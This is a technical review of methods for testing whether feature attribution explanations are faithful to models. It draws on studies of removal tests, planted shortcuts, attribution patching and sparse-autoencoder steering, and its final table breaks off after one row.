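Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this made an existing version of sufficiency misleading. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the expected number of retained words ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, compared with about 0.09 for DeepLIFT, saliency and Integrated Gradients.

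Huang and Chan solve this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.09 into 0.9 and 0.3. The order stays the same, but the expected share of words kept rises from 45% to 60%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

After this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models and all five datasets. But the attribution methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

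### How weakly the tests correlate

If the tests measured one underlying quality, they should at least agree on which explanations are better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this on 10,000 small photographs with a network that classified 86% of them correctly. They used three tests:

- **Highest first:** delete pixels from the highest score down and average the fall in output. A large fall is good.
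- **Lowest first:** delete pixels from the lowest score up. A small fall is good.
- **Single pixels:** correlate each pixel's score with the fall in output when that pixel alone changes. A high correlation is good.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between test results across images. The last row compares two versions of the highest-first test, one replacing pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours.

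| Tests compared | Saliency | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels and highest first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Single pixels and lowest first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Highest first and lowest first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Highest first, average and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

A small fall in output is good in the lowest-first test, so the figures in the second and third rows should be negative if the tests agree. The slightly negative figures in the second row show weak agreement, though Tomsett and colleagues count them as evidence of inconsistency. The 0.77 for DeepSHAP in the third row does show disagreement. DeepSHAP tended to do well by one test on the same images where it did badly by the other, possibly because the output for some images falls easily whatever one deletes.

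The overall rankings of methods also conflicted. Either gradient times input or DeepSHAP did best in the highest-first test, depending on the replacement colour. In the lowest-first test, gradient times input came last, and one of the two best methods was an edge detector that ignores the network. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. A method can therefore do well on this test without revealing anything about the network.

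Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. They tested only one small network and present these results as a warning about what can happen.

### A credit denial with two defensible answers

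Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove most of this conflict, because the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but the requirement does not specify what the explanation claims. A list of words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. The comprehensiveness measure checks the first claim, and the sufficiency measure checks the second. A tester must also decide which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results.

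The three-input model supports their argument, because tests on it conflict even though every number is exact. But unfamiliar inputs or unequal numbers of words can still cause errors that mislead a tester who has already chosen a precise question.

They apply it to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Under official guidance, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline.

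In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

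Applying the two removal tests to the log-odds gives the following results for three possible notices:

| Reasons named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history and utilisation | 5.5 | 4 |

The Shapley notice scores best on sufficiency, because delinquency and inquiries raise the risk on their own. The notice naming utilisation and delinquency scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting both would remove the most risk.

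Shanklin and colleagues see the notice's purpose as a reason to favour factors that applicants could usefully correct. But they do not recommend always ranking factors by their individual effects, because factors that can replace each other receive no credit under that ranking.

The legal setting gives clearer guidance on the baseline. In a notice, the lender explains why it did not approve the application, and the official guidance gives the example of comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore prefer a baseline close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allowed for such a baseline, but their example used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

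### Conclusions that survive a change of test

The conclusion that attributions contain some information about the model holds only partly across several versions of the test. Random scores came last on Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test. But on their corrected comprehensiveness test with Llama, where higher is better, random scores averaged 0.779, above attention's 0.768.

Most conclusions about which method is best are less stable. In Huang and Chan's sufficiency results, DeepLIFT beat saliency on Llama, 0.505 to 0.500, but lost on the language model Mistral, 0.460 to 0.467. Hesse and colleagues report that signed scores often did better than absolute values, contrary to earlier work.

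Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found more stability in their fine-tuned model, where three editors and four cruder replacements ranked the attribution methods similarly. With one editor on SST-2, when words were ranked by the length of the gradient vector, the label changed after an average of 33.5% of them were hidden, compared with 44.6% for random scores and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. These averages count a failure to change the label as 50%. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated Integrated Gradients with only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20, so its poor result may come from a rough approximation. For the instruction-following model, only the three editors gave similar rankings, and their agreement is weaker evidence because they learned from the same kind of examples.

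Hase and colleagues report the most consistent comparison between two methods. LIME beat Integrated Gradients on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on all five datasets in their main results, whether or not the models were trained on inputs with missing words. This is strong evidence that LIME is better at finding words whose removal changes these models' outputs. It is weaker evidence that LIME is more faithful in general, because LIME fits its scores to the effects of removing words, and Hase and colleagues removed words the same way when running LIME as in the tests.

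Only one method consistently beat a search through random selections, and Hase and colleagues had designed it to search directly for the selection with the best test score. A method can therefore score best by optimising for the test, so its score alone cannot show whether it would also identify the features that a model is known to use.

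## Whether plausible methods find features that were planted in the data

Experimenters can control what a model uses by planting a feature in its training data. They make the feature predict the label, train a model, confirm that the model relies on the feature, and see how highly each attribution method ranks it. They usually choose a feature that no person would give as a reason for the prediction, such as a coloured square in the corner of a picture or the word "the". A method that only favours conspicuous objects or emotive words could give a plausible attribution for such a model, but it would miss the planted feature.

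Planting a feature is a poor test of an attribution method unless the model uses that feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network learned to classify both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but the central ones only half the time, no better than guessing. An attribution that ignored the central objects would therefore have been correct, even though the researchers had planted them as clues to the label.

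### Training networks to give plausible attributions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used planted shortcuts to test explanation-guided training. In this training, people mark the part of each input that should determine the label, and the network learns from both the marks and the labels. Developers hope that a network whose attributions point to the right part of an image will also base its predictions on that part.

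Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the clothing. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a type of background matched to the class, or a tint over the whole image. Depending on the experiment, the shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Ordinary networks learned the shortcuts. The more reliable the shortcut was in training, the worse they did on test images where it was random, and they could often name the class from the coloured square alone.

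The researchers then tried two ways of using the marks. They either penalised the network when its gradients highlighted anything other than the clothing, or gave it extra training images that showed the clothing on a plain background.

Penalising the gradients made the attributions much more plausible, raising the share that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, so the networks had barely changed what they relied on. The plain-background images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with only modest gains in plausibility. Both accuracy gains may be overstated, because for each setting the researchers reported results for the guidance strength that gave the highest accuracy on images with random shortcuts.

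The gains in plausibility also depended on the attribution method. They were clearest for saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which all use gradients, as the penalty did. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and measure the change in output. If the networks had come to rely on the clothing, hiding it should have changed the output more, and these methods should have detected that. Plausibility is weaker evidence of what drives a prediction when training has rewarded it, as is agreement between explainers in the networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained to produce it.

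In one experiment, the square matched the class 95% of the time, and Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their forms of guidance. The network became more accurate on images with random squares and less able to classify from the square alone, and its attributions moved towards the clothing. Yet the attributions scored lower on a removal test of faithfulness than before. The researchers suggest that the attributions had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's reliance had. Before the guidance, attributions could do well on the test by highlighting the square, which was faithful to the network even though it looked wrong.

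The tint illustrates a general limit of heatmaps. It covers both the clothing and the background, so a network that used only the tint could have a heatmap centred on the clothing, and nobody could tell from the heatmap that the clothing's shape was irrelevant.

### Planted variants in genetic data

Genetic data make a harder test, because there are far more features and few people have any intuition about which ones should score highly. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from over half a million genetic variants. Their data came from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. To these they added 400 artificial variants, which they generated so that each kind was weakly related to height in a different way:

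- **Additive (100 variants):** each copy of the variant has the same effect.
- **Dominant (100):** one copy has the full effect.
- **Recessive (100):** only two copies together have an effect.
- **Interacting (50 pairs):** neither variant predicts height alone, but the combination does.

They averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 people held out of training and counted how many planted variants each method ranked in the top 1%. To estimate precision, they trained another network with a decoy added for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes between people, so decoys cannot help predict height, and the number in the top 1% indicates how many real variants ranked there are also useless. They measured stability by how much a variant's score varied across ten networks, relative to its average.

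| Method | Additive found | Dominant found | Recessive found | Interacting found | Precision | Variation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 100% | 99% | 15% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| DeepLIFT | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 100% | 99% | 24% | 21% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
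| Separate regression for each variant | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Saliency, the simplest method, had the best overall score. It was also the most stable by this measure, although a caption in the supplement ranks it as the least stable.

DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients did almost equally well on every measure, which suggests that their rankings were very similar. A researcher who relied on the agreement among all three would still have missed about 60% of the dominant variants. Saliency's high scores for those variants show that the network responded to them.

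The misses are probably due in part to the baseline, which was the most common genotype for each variant. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant. For everyone else the variant equalled its baseline, so all three methods gave it a score of zero, which pulled down its average. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the genotypes, which moves almost everyone off the baseline and may be why it raised DeepLIFT's figure to 99%. If this explanation is right, the three methods were not wrong to give these variants low average scores, since a variant that few people carry contributes little to the average prediction, but they were a poor choice for listing the variants the network had learned.

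The low figures for recessive and interacting variants are harder to interpret, because Reynolds and Pan did not report checking that the network used each planted variant. The network may have failed to learn many of them, in which case it was correct for the methods to leave them out.

### Random labels and altered bird photographs

An earlier experiment avoided this uncertainty by making every original feature useless for predicting the labels. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of similar bird species and replaced the labels at random. They altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark or changing the blur, brightness, hue or noise within a known region. Nothing else in the images predicted the new labels, so a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration.

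They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, almost all the attribution should have fallen within the region that the alteration could affect. None of the five methods they tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed that much there. SHAP came closest. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with the 40% expected from random scores.

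The methods often highlighted a watermark's position better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can correctly label an image negative because the watermark is missing, but it is not obvious how a heatmap could show that a blank patch of sky was the reason. SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, though Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

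They ran a similar test of attention on beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were random. The useful articles received 12.0% of the attention and the useless ones 12.6%. This fits Jain and Wallace's suggestion that recurrent networks spread information between positions.

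Rationale models, in which one part selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, did much better. In the simpler version of the test, nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they still selected mostly articles but often included useless ones. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may have no effect.

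### Gradients in the wrong half of the image

Gradients can also highlight parts of an image that lack the useful feature but where it appears in other images. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which every image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other always contains the same uninformative square with two diagonals. In ordinary networks, the gradients highlighted both blocks.

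A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is the sum of the evidence in the two positions, f = top + bottom, where a digit contributes 1 or −1 and the square contributes 0. The slope with respect to each position is 1 wherever the digit is, so saliency scores both positions equally. Gradient times input would give the square a score of zero. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage and proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

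They count this as a failure, which it is if the attribution is meant to show what drove this particular prediction. But the slope in the simple model correctly measures sensitivity, because putting evidence in the other position would change the output.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, and in these networks the gradients highlighted only the digit. Whether saliency finds a planted feature can therefore depend on how the network was trained, even with the same data and attribution method.

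### Invented words and the choice of settings

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They invented words and added examples in which these words alone determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, the word did so only if a second special word was also present. In the third, two words appeared together and their order determined the label. To make the pairs less conspicuous, the researchers also scattered single words from the pairs through ordinary examples, where the words had no bearing on the label.

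On test examples where the shortcut determined the label, every model trained with shortcuts was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same examples, so nothing else in those examples could have indicated the label.

The table gives some of the results for SST-2, whose sentences average 20 words. Each figure is the share of the shortcut's words that a method ranked first, if the shortcut was a single word, or in the top two, if it was a pair. Random scores would rank a single-word shortcut first about 5% of the time.

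| Method and setting | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent network, single word | Recurrent network, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, marker as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
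| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each word's vector of numbers into one score, a choice that papers often mention in passing. Taking the vector's length found nearly every shortcut in BERT, while taking the mean, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel, missed more than half. According to Bastings and colleagues, this explains why another team that used the mean had found only 12% to 13% of single-word shortcuts in SST-2.

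The length of the gradient, the best method for BERT, found only about half of each ordered pair for the recurrent network, while gradient times input, one of the worst for BERT, found 92%. These differences are large, but smaller ones between methods may be accidental because each result comes from a single training run.

Two methods also agreed closely while often picking the wrong words, so comparing only those two would not have revealed the error. On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision, to two decimal places, for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. They almost certainly picked mostly the same words, but their precision was only 0.29 to 0.59. On long film reviews with the two-word shortcut that ignored order, a reader would have had to go more than 200 words down either ranking, on average, to find both words.

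### A network with weights set by hand

Even a model that passes such checks might use only part of a planted feature. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by setting a network's weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours in an image and chooses the most common colour. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer, pixels of competing colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect, so they knew the correct sign of every pixel's attribution.

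DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well enough to pass the test when the signs of its attributions were ignored, but it failed on both positive and negative pixels when they were checked separately. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Someone looking only at which parts of the heatmap were highlighted would miss these errors. They matter because a loan applicant, for example, could not rely on a method that confuses reasons for approval with reasons for rejection.

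The baseline may partly explain DeepSHAP's failure. DeepSHAP used black, while the true background was a dark grey that people can hardly tell from black. Zhang and colleagues had built the network to react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, to imitate how trained networks treat unfamiliar inputs. Integrated Gradients failed with the black baseline but passed with the grey one. In a simpler task, where the background was black and only white pixels mattered, DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels almost perfectly. But that task had no competing colours, so it did not repeat the test of positive against negative pixels.

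Few users would suspect that such a small difference in shade could decide whether a method works. With an ordinary trained network, they would also have no correct answer to check the method's output against.

### Plausibility and consistency in language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested both plausibility and faithfulness on the same models, but without planting features in the data. For plausibility, they used subject-verb agreement. For example, the next verb after "the consultant that loves the parents" should be singular, to agree with "consultant". A plausible attribution scores "consultant" above "parents" if the model predicts a singular verb, and "parents" above "consultant" if it wrongly predicts a plural one. This is a better test than comparing attributions with fixed human annotations, because the expected answer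 depends on what the model predicted.

Two of the four datasets were about verbs, and two were about whether a pronoun is masculine or feminine. For a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, SmoothGrad passed 84% to 99% of the time, Integrated Gradients 73% to 85%, and the plain gradient method 55% to 78%. Even the ranking by plausibility varied with the model, since Integrated Gradients did best on three of the four datasets for another type of network, called a QRNN.

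Their faithfulness tests measured consistency. One compared a model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. The other replaced nouns with similar ones, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the attributions stayed the same. Consistency is desirable, but a method that always scored the first noun highest would pass both tests without using the model. Ranking first for both plausibility and consistency would therefore not prove that a method finds the words a model relies on, whereas planting features in the data tests this directly.

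The two approaches can also favour different settings. Ding and Koehn multiplied each gradient by the word's embedding because using the gradient's length had done much worse in their preliminary tests. In Bastings and colleagues' BERT models, using the length was nearly perfect, while multiplying by the embedding did poorly. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks were different. But a developer who chose a setting because it gave plausible results on grammar could easily choose the wrong one for finding shortcuts.

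### Whether planted features are too simple

A reasonable objection to these tests is that planted features are simpler than natural ones. An invented word that always determines the label is unlike the weak, overlapping clues in a real film review. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their artificial variants may not capture the correlations between neighbouring variants in real DNA, and Dembinsky and colleagues say that their shortcuts simplify the confounding found in practice. A method that finds planted features may therefore miss natural ones. The experiments also suggest this, since methods that found every additive variant found only about a fifth of the interacting ones.

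The objection is weaker when a method fails to find the planted feature. If a method cannot find the only word that determines the label, there is little reason to expect it to find something subtler. Still, planted features can be hard to find for artificial reasons. The model learns an invented word's embedding only from the planted examples. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both multiply by that embedding, so an unusual one could lower their scores in a way that ordinary words would not.

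Some methods did succeed. Saliency placed 99 of 100 dominant variants in the top 1% of more than half a million variants, although each was only weakly related to height. LIME was the most dependable method in Bastings and colleagues' experiments. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, its precision was at least 0.58 for both models on every dataset and shortcut. It was also the only method they tested that removes words and observes the output. These results show that attributions can contain information about what a model uses. But it is hard for users to choose a method, because the method or setting that works changes from one model to another, and its heatmaps need not look any better than the rest.

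Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, a developer train a similar one with a known planted feature and check that the chosen method finds it. Bastings and colleagues propose much the same procedure, starting from the kind of shortcut the developer suspects. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the developer guessing correctly what kind of feature the real model uses. If a developer had planted only single words in the recurrent network, the length of the gradient would have found 95% of them, and the developer would have had no warning that it misses about half of every ordered pair.

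## Whether methods that agree predict the effects of interventions

Most models have no planted feature, but researchers can still compare attribution scores with the measured effects of changing inputs or internal values. If the scores are right, large scores should correspond to large effects. Researchers can also use these measurements to test the convergence argument, by checking whether two methods that agree with each other also agree with the measured effects.

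*ContextCite* (2024), which traces a language model's answer to passages in its prompt, uses the linear datamodeling score. The tester removes random sets of passages and, for each set, adds up the attribution scores of the remaining passages to predict the answer's probability. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses this measure.

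As with infidelity, the result depends on what the tester removes. In the three-input model where either x₁ or x₂ is enough, Integrated Gradients does better than leave-one-out across all eight combinations of inputs (a correlation of 0.81 versus 0.57), but worse if the tester removes only one input at a time.

### Edits at token positions in two reasoning models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested Integrated Gradients on Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which write out their reasoning. The models judged whether a story's author had behaved badly. In some prompts, the user suggested that the author was in the wrong.

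The researchers trained a small network to edit the model's internal activations at each token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads) instead of deleting the tokens themselves. The edits were trained to make the model's predictions with the suggestion resemble its predictions without it, or the reverse. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to divide the improvement in this match among the edits, then removed one edit at a time and measured how much worse the match became.

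For each response, they compared scores and effects for ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. For Integrated Gradients, the median Spearman correlation was 0.58 on Gemma and 0.68 on DeepSeek. The size of the edit alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so Integrated Gradients added some information. RelP, which changes how gradients pass back through certain layers, had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16.

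The correlations for Integrated Gradients were lower when Im and colleagues included every token in a small sample of responses. They suspect that noise among the many tokens with scores near zero caused the drop. Their choice of ten edits probably also raised the original correlations, because telling a few extreme cases from random ones is easier than ranking hundreds of ordinary tokens.

The attributions were not very plausible. Many of the highest scores fell on line breaks, punctuation and the wording of the question, and few on words that seemed important to the reasoning. For Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents scored in the top 5%. To test whether these tokens affected the predictions, the researchers replaced the original models' activations at the question and filler tokens with activations from the other prompt. This closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for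 Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, much more than replacing activations at the same number of random tokens. Someone who rejected the heatmaps as implausible would have missed a real effect, although most of the gap remained unexplained.

### The same formulas inside a model

Researchers also apply attribution formulas to a model's internal parts, such as single units or attention heads, which move information between tokens. They use the part's activation in place of the input feature, and often use its activation on a contrasting prompt as the baseline.

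Activation patching measures a part's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the part's activation with its value from the other prompt, and records the change in the output. This takes one run per part, so many researchers use a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here a and a′ are the part's activations on the original and contrasting prompts. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with a chosen baseline, and one backward pass computes it for every part. It is meant to approximate the quantity that activation patching measures, so a gap between the estimate and the patching result cannot be explained by the two methods measuring different things.

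Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that estimated effects can differ greatly from measured ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of attention heads ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. When GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right name, one head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution, because its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small.

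The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line. With δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the largest term it leaves out is

½ · δᵀHδ

This curvature could come from the part itself or from the layers after it. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between a unit's own curvature and the curvature of the whole network, so the errors come mostly from how later layers respond.

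On the GPT-2 task, adding the missing term in five small steps reduced the average error for the five most important parts from 18% to 3% of the range of measured effects. Integrated Gradients did about as well. When only one part changes, completeness makes an exact Integrated Gradients score equal to the measured effect, so both corrections should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on factual questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, both had an error of 41%, compared with 52% for the simple estimate. Either the corrections needed many more steps or the scores and measurements differed in some other way.

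*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, four parts accounted for 80% of the error, and the estimates for a given part tended to be wrong in the same direction each time. A score that stays the same across many prompts may therefore be wrong on all of them, and averaging will not fix it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead measured effects exactly on a few prompts and used each part's average error to correct its estimates on others. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

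Attribution patching can also fail almost completely to approximate activation patching. For π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.10 between the two.

### Three methods that agree about a language model's features

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the convergence argument more directly in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are usually zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single recognisable concept. Theirs had 32,768 features and read activations from the middle of GPT-2 Small, at the last token of each film-review sentence in SST-2.

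The study had three steps:

1. Train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a sentence is positive or negative.
2. Score the features' importance to this classifier with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.
3. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, which researchers call steering, and record how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

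The three methods gave identical scores for a linear classifier, as the algebra requires. The table gives Spearman correlations for a small neural network that used 116 features and classified 73.5% of sentences correctly.

| | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with SHAP | – | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
| Size of the steering effect | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
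| Direction of the steering effect | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The methods agreed with one another much more closely than with the steering effects. After correction for the number of tests, only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found causally important features.

This conclusion is too broad for the experiment, because the scores explain the classifier while the effects come from GPT-2. Suppose two features nearly always occur together, and the classifier reads one while GPT-2 uses the other. A perfect attribution for the classifier would give its top score to a feature that has no effect in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up to test the explanations against the language model itself. Their results are a good reason not to choose features for steering by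 how important they are to a separate classifier. But to show that the methods were wrong about the classifier, they would have had to change the features and record the classifier's output.

Steering at tokens other than the one scored is a smaller mismatch, but it also weakened the correlation. The scores describe the features at the last token, and the results in the table come from steering only at that token. When the researchers steered at every token instead, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.21 for SHAP and from 0.28 to 0.15 for Integrated Gradients.

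Averaging the scores across sentences may explain why they failed to predict direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average value in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the true difference is close to zero and the sign of the measured difference is largely due to chance. The classifier's weights alone avoid this problem, and they predicted the direction of steering effects with a correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the attributions. Exact Shapley values cancel in the same way on any model, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses their signs. All three methods also used the same 100 background sentences, so some of their agreement may come from chance in how that sample was drawn.

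Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging, but they predicted the effects of removing features only slightly better. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. For the size of the effect, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.08.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores ranked the features whose activations had changed above the others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A random ranking would give 0.5. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 when they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted the only emotive word from a sentence.

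They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may be another reason, since the added clause always came at the end, right beside the token whose features they scored, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Attribution methods also generally handle absence poorly, as Zhou and colleagues found with missing watermarks.

### Direct contributions in a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models with 32 layers each. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, which processes each token separately, so each model has 64 parts. The final score is a weighted sum of what these parts add to the model's internal state, plus a contribution from the input and a constant. Nadaf used each part's share of the sum as its attribution. This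 method is simpler than SHAP or Integrated Gradients but, like them, divides the output exactly.

Nadaf then replaced each part's activations with those from a worse response and measured the change in the score. The Spearman correlations between the sizes of the attributions and the effects ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, with a mean of −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, and each model had only three pairs, so the individual figures are unreliable, but none of the six was even moderately positive.

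A negative correlation can arise without any error in the calculation. Suppose an early part adds 1 to the output directly and also causes a late part to add 2. Removing the early part lowers the output by 3, because the late part's contribution disappears too. Removing the late part lowers it by only 2, even though its direct contribution is larger. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, the last MLP block had the largest attribution and the first had the largest measured effect.

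Nadaf also argues that late parts can have little effect because parallel parts compensate for them. This can't explain the near-zero effect of the last MLP block, since no later layer can compensate for it. Replacing the block's activation should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. If that difference was large, the attribution and the intervention cannot have measured the same thing, perhaps because the responses had different lengths.

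This kind of attribution predicts the effects of interventions better in other models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the direct contributions of attention heads in language models agreed strongly with the effects of removing those heads.

### Matching the scores to the intervention

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) could compare attributions with a complete set of measured effects. The study used flyvis, a network that imitates the fruit fly's visual system and follows the wiring of real flies. Flyvis has only 604 kinds of connection, so Dhawan could intervene on each one, and did so in ten trained versions of the network for two behaviours. The first is the response to moving stripes. The second is the response to stripes whose contrast flips as they move, which the network detects as backward motion.

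There were three ways to remove a connection's signal: set it to zero, replace it with its average over other films, or replace it with the signal from the other behaviour. Each requires a different gradient estimate. With w for the strength of the connection, r for the replacement signal and x for the input to the receiving cells,

effect of setting to zero ≈ w · ∂f/∂w

effect of replacing ≈ w · ∂f/∂w − r · ∂f/∂x

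Integrated Gradients can also use a path that ends at the chosen replacement. The table compares scores that match the intervention with scores that do not. The two stripe columns give Spearman correlations over all 604 connections, and the last column shows how well the scores separated the 20 most important connections from the rest.

| Scores designed for | Effects measured with | Moving stripes | Flipping stripes | AUROC for top 20 |
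|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
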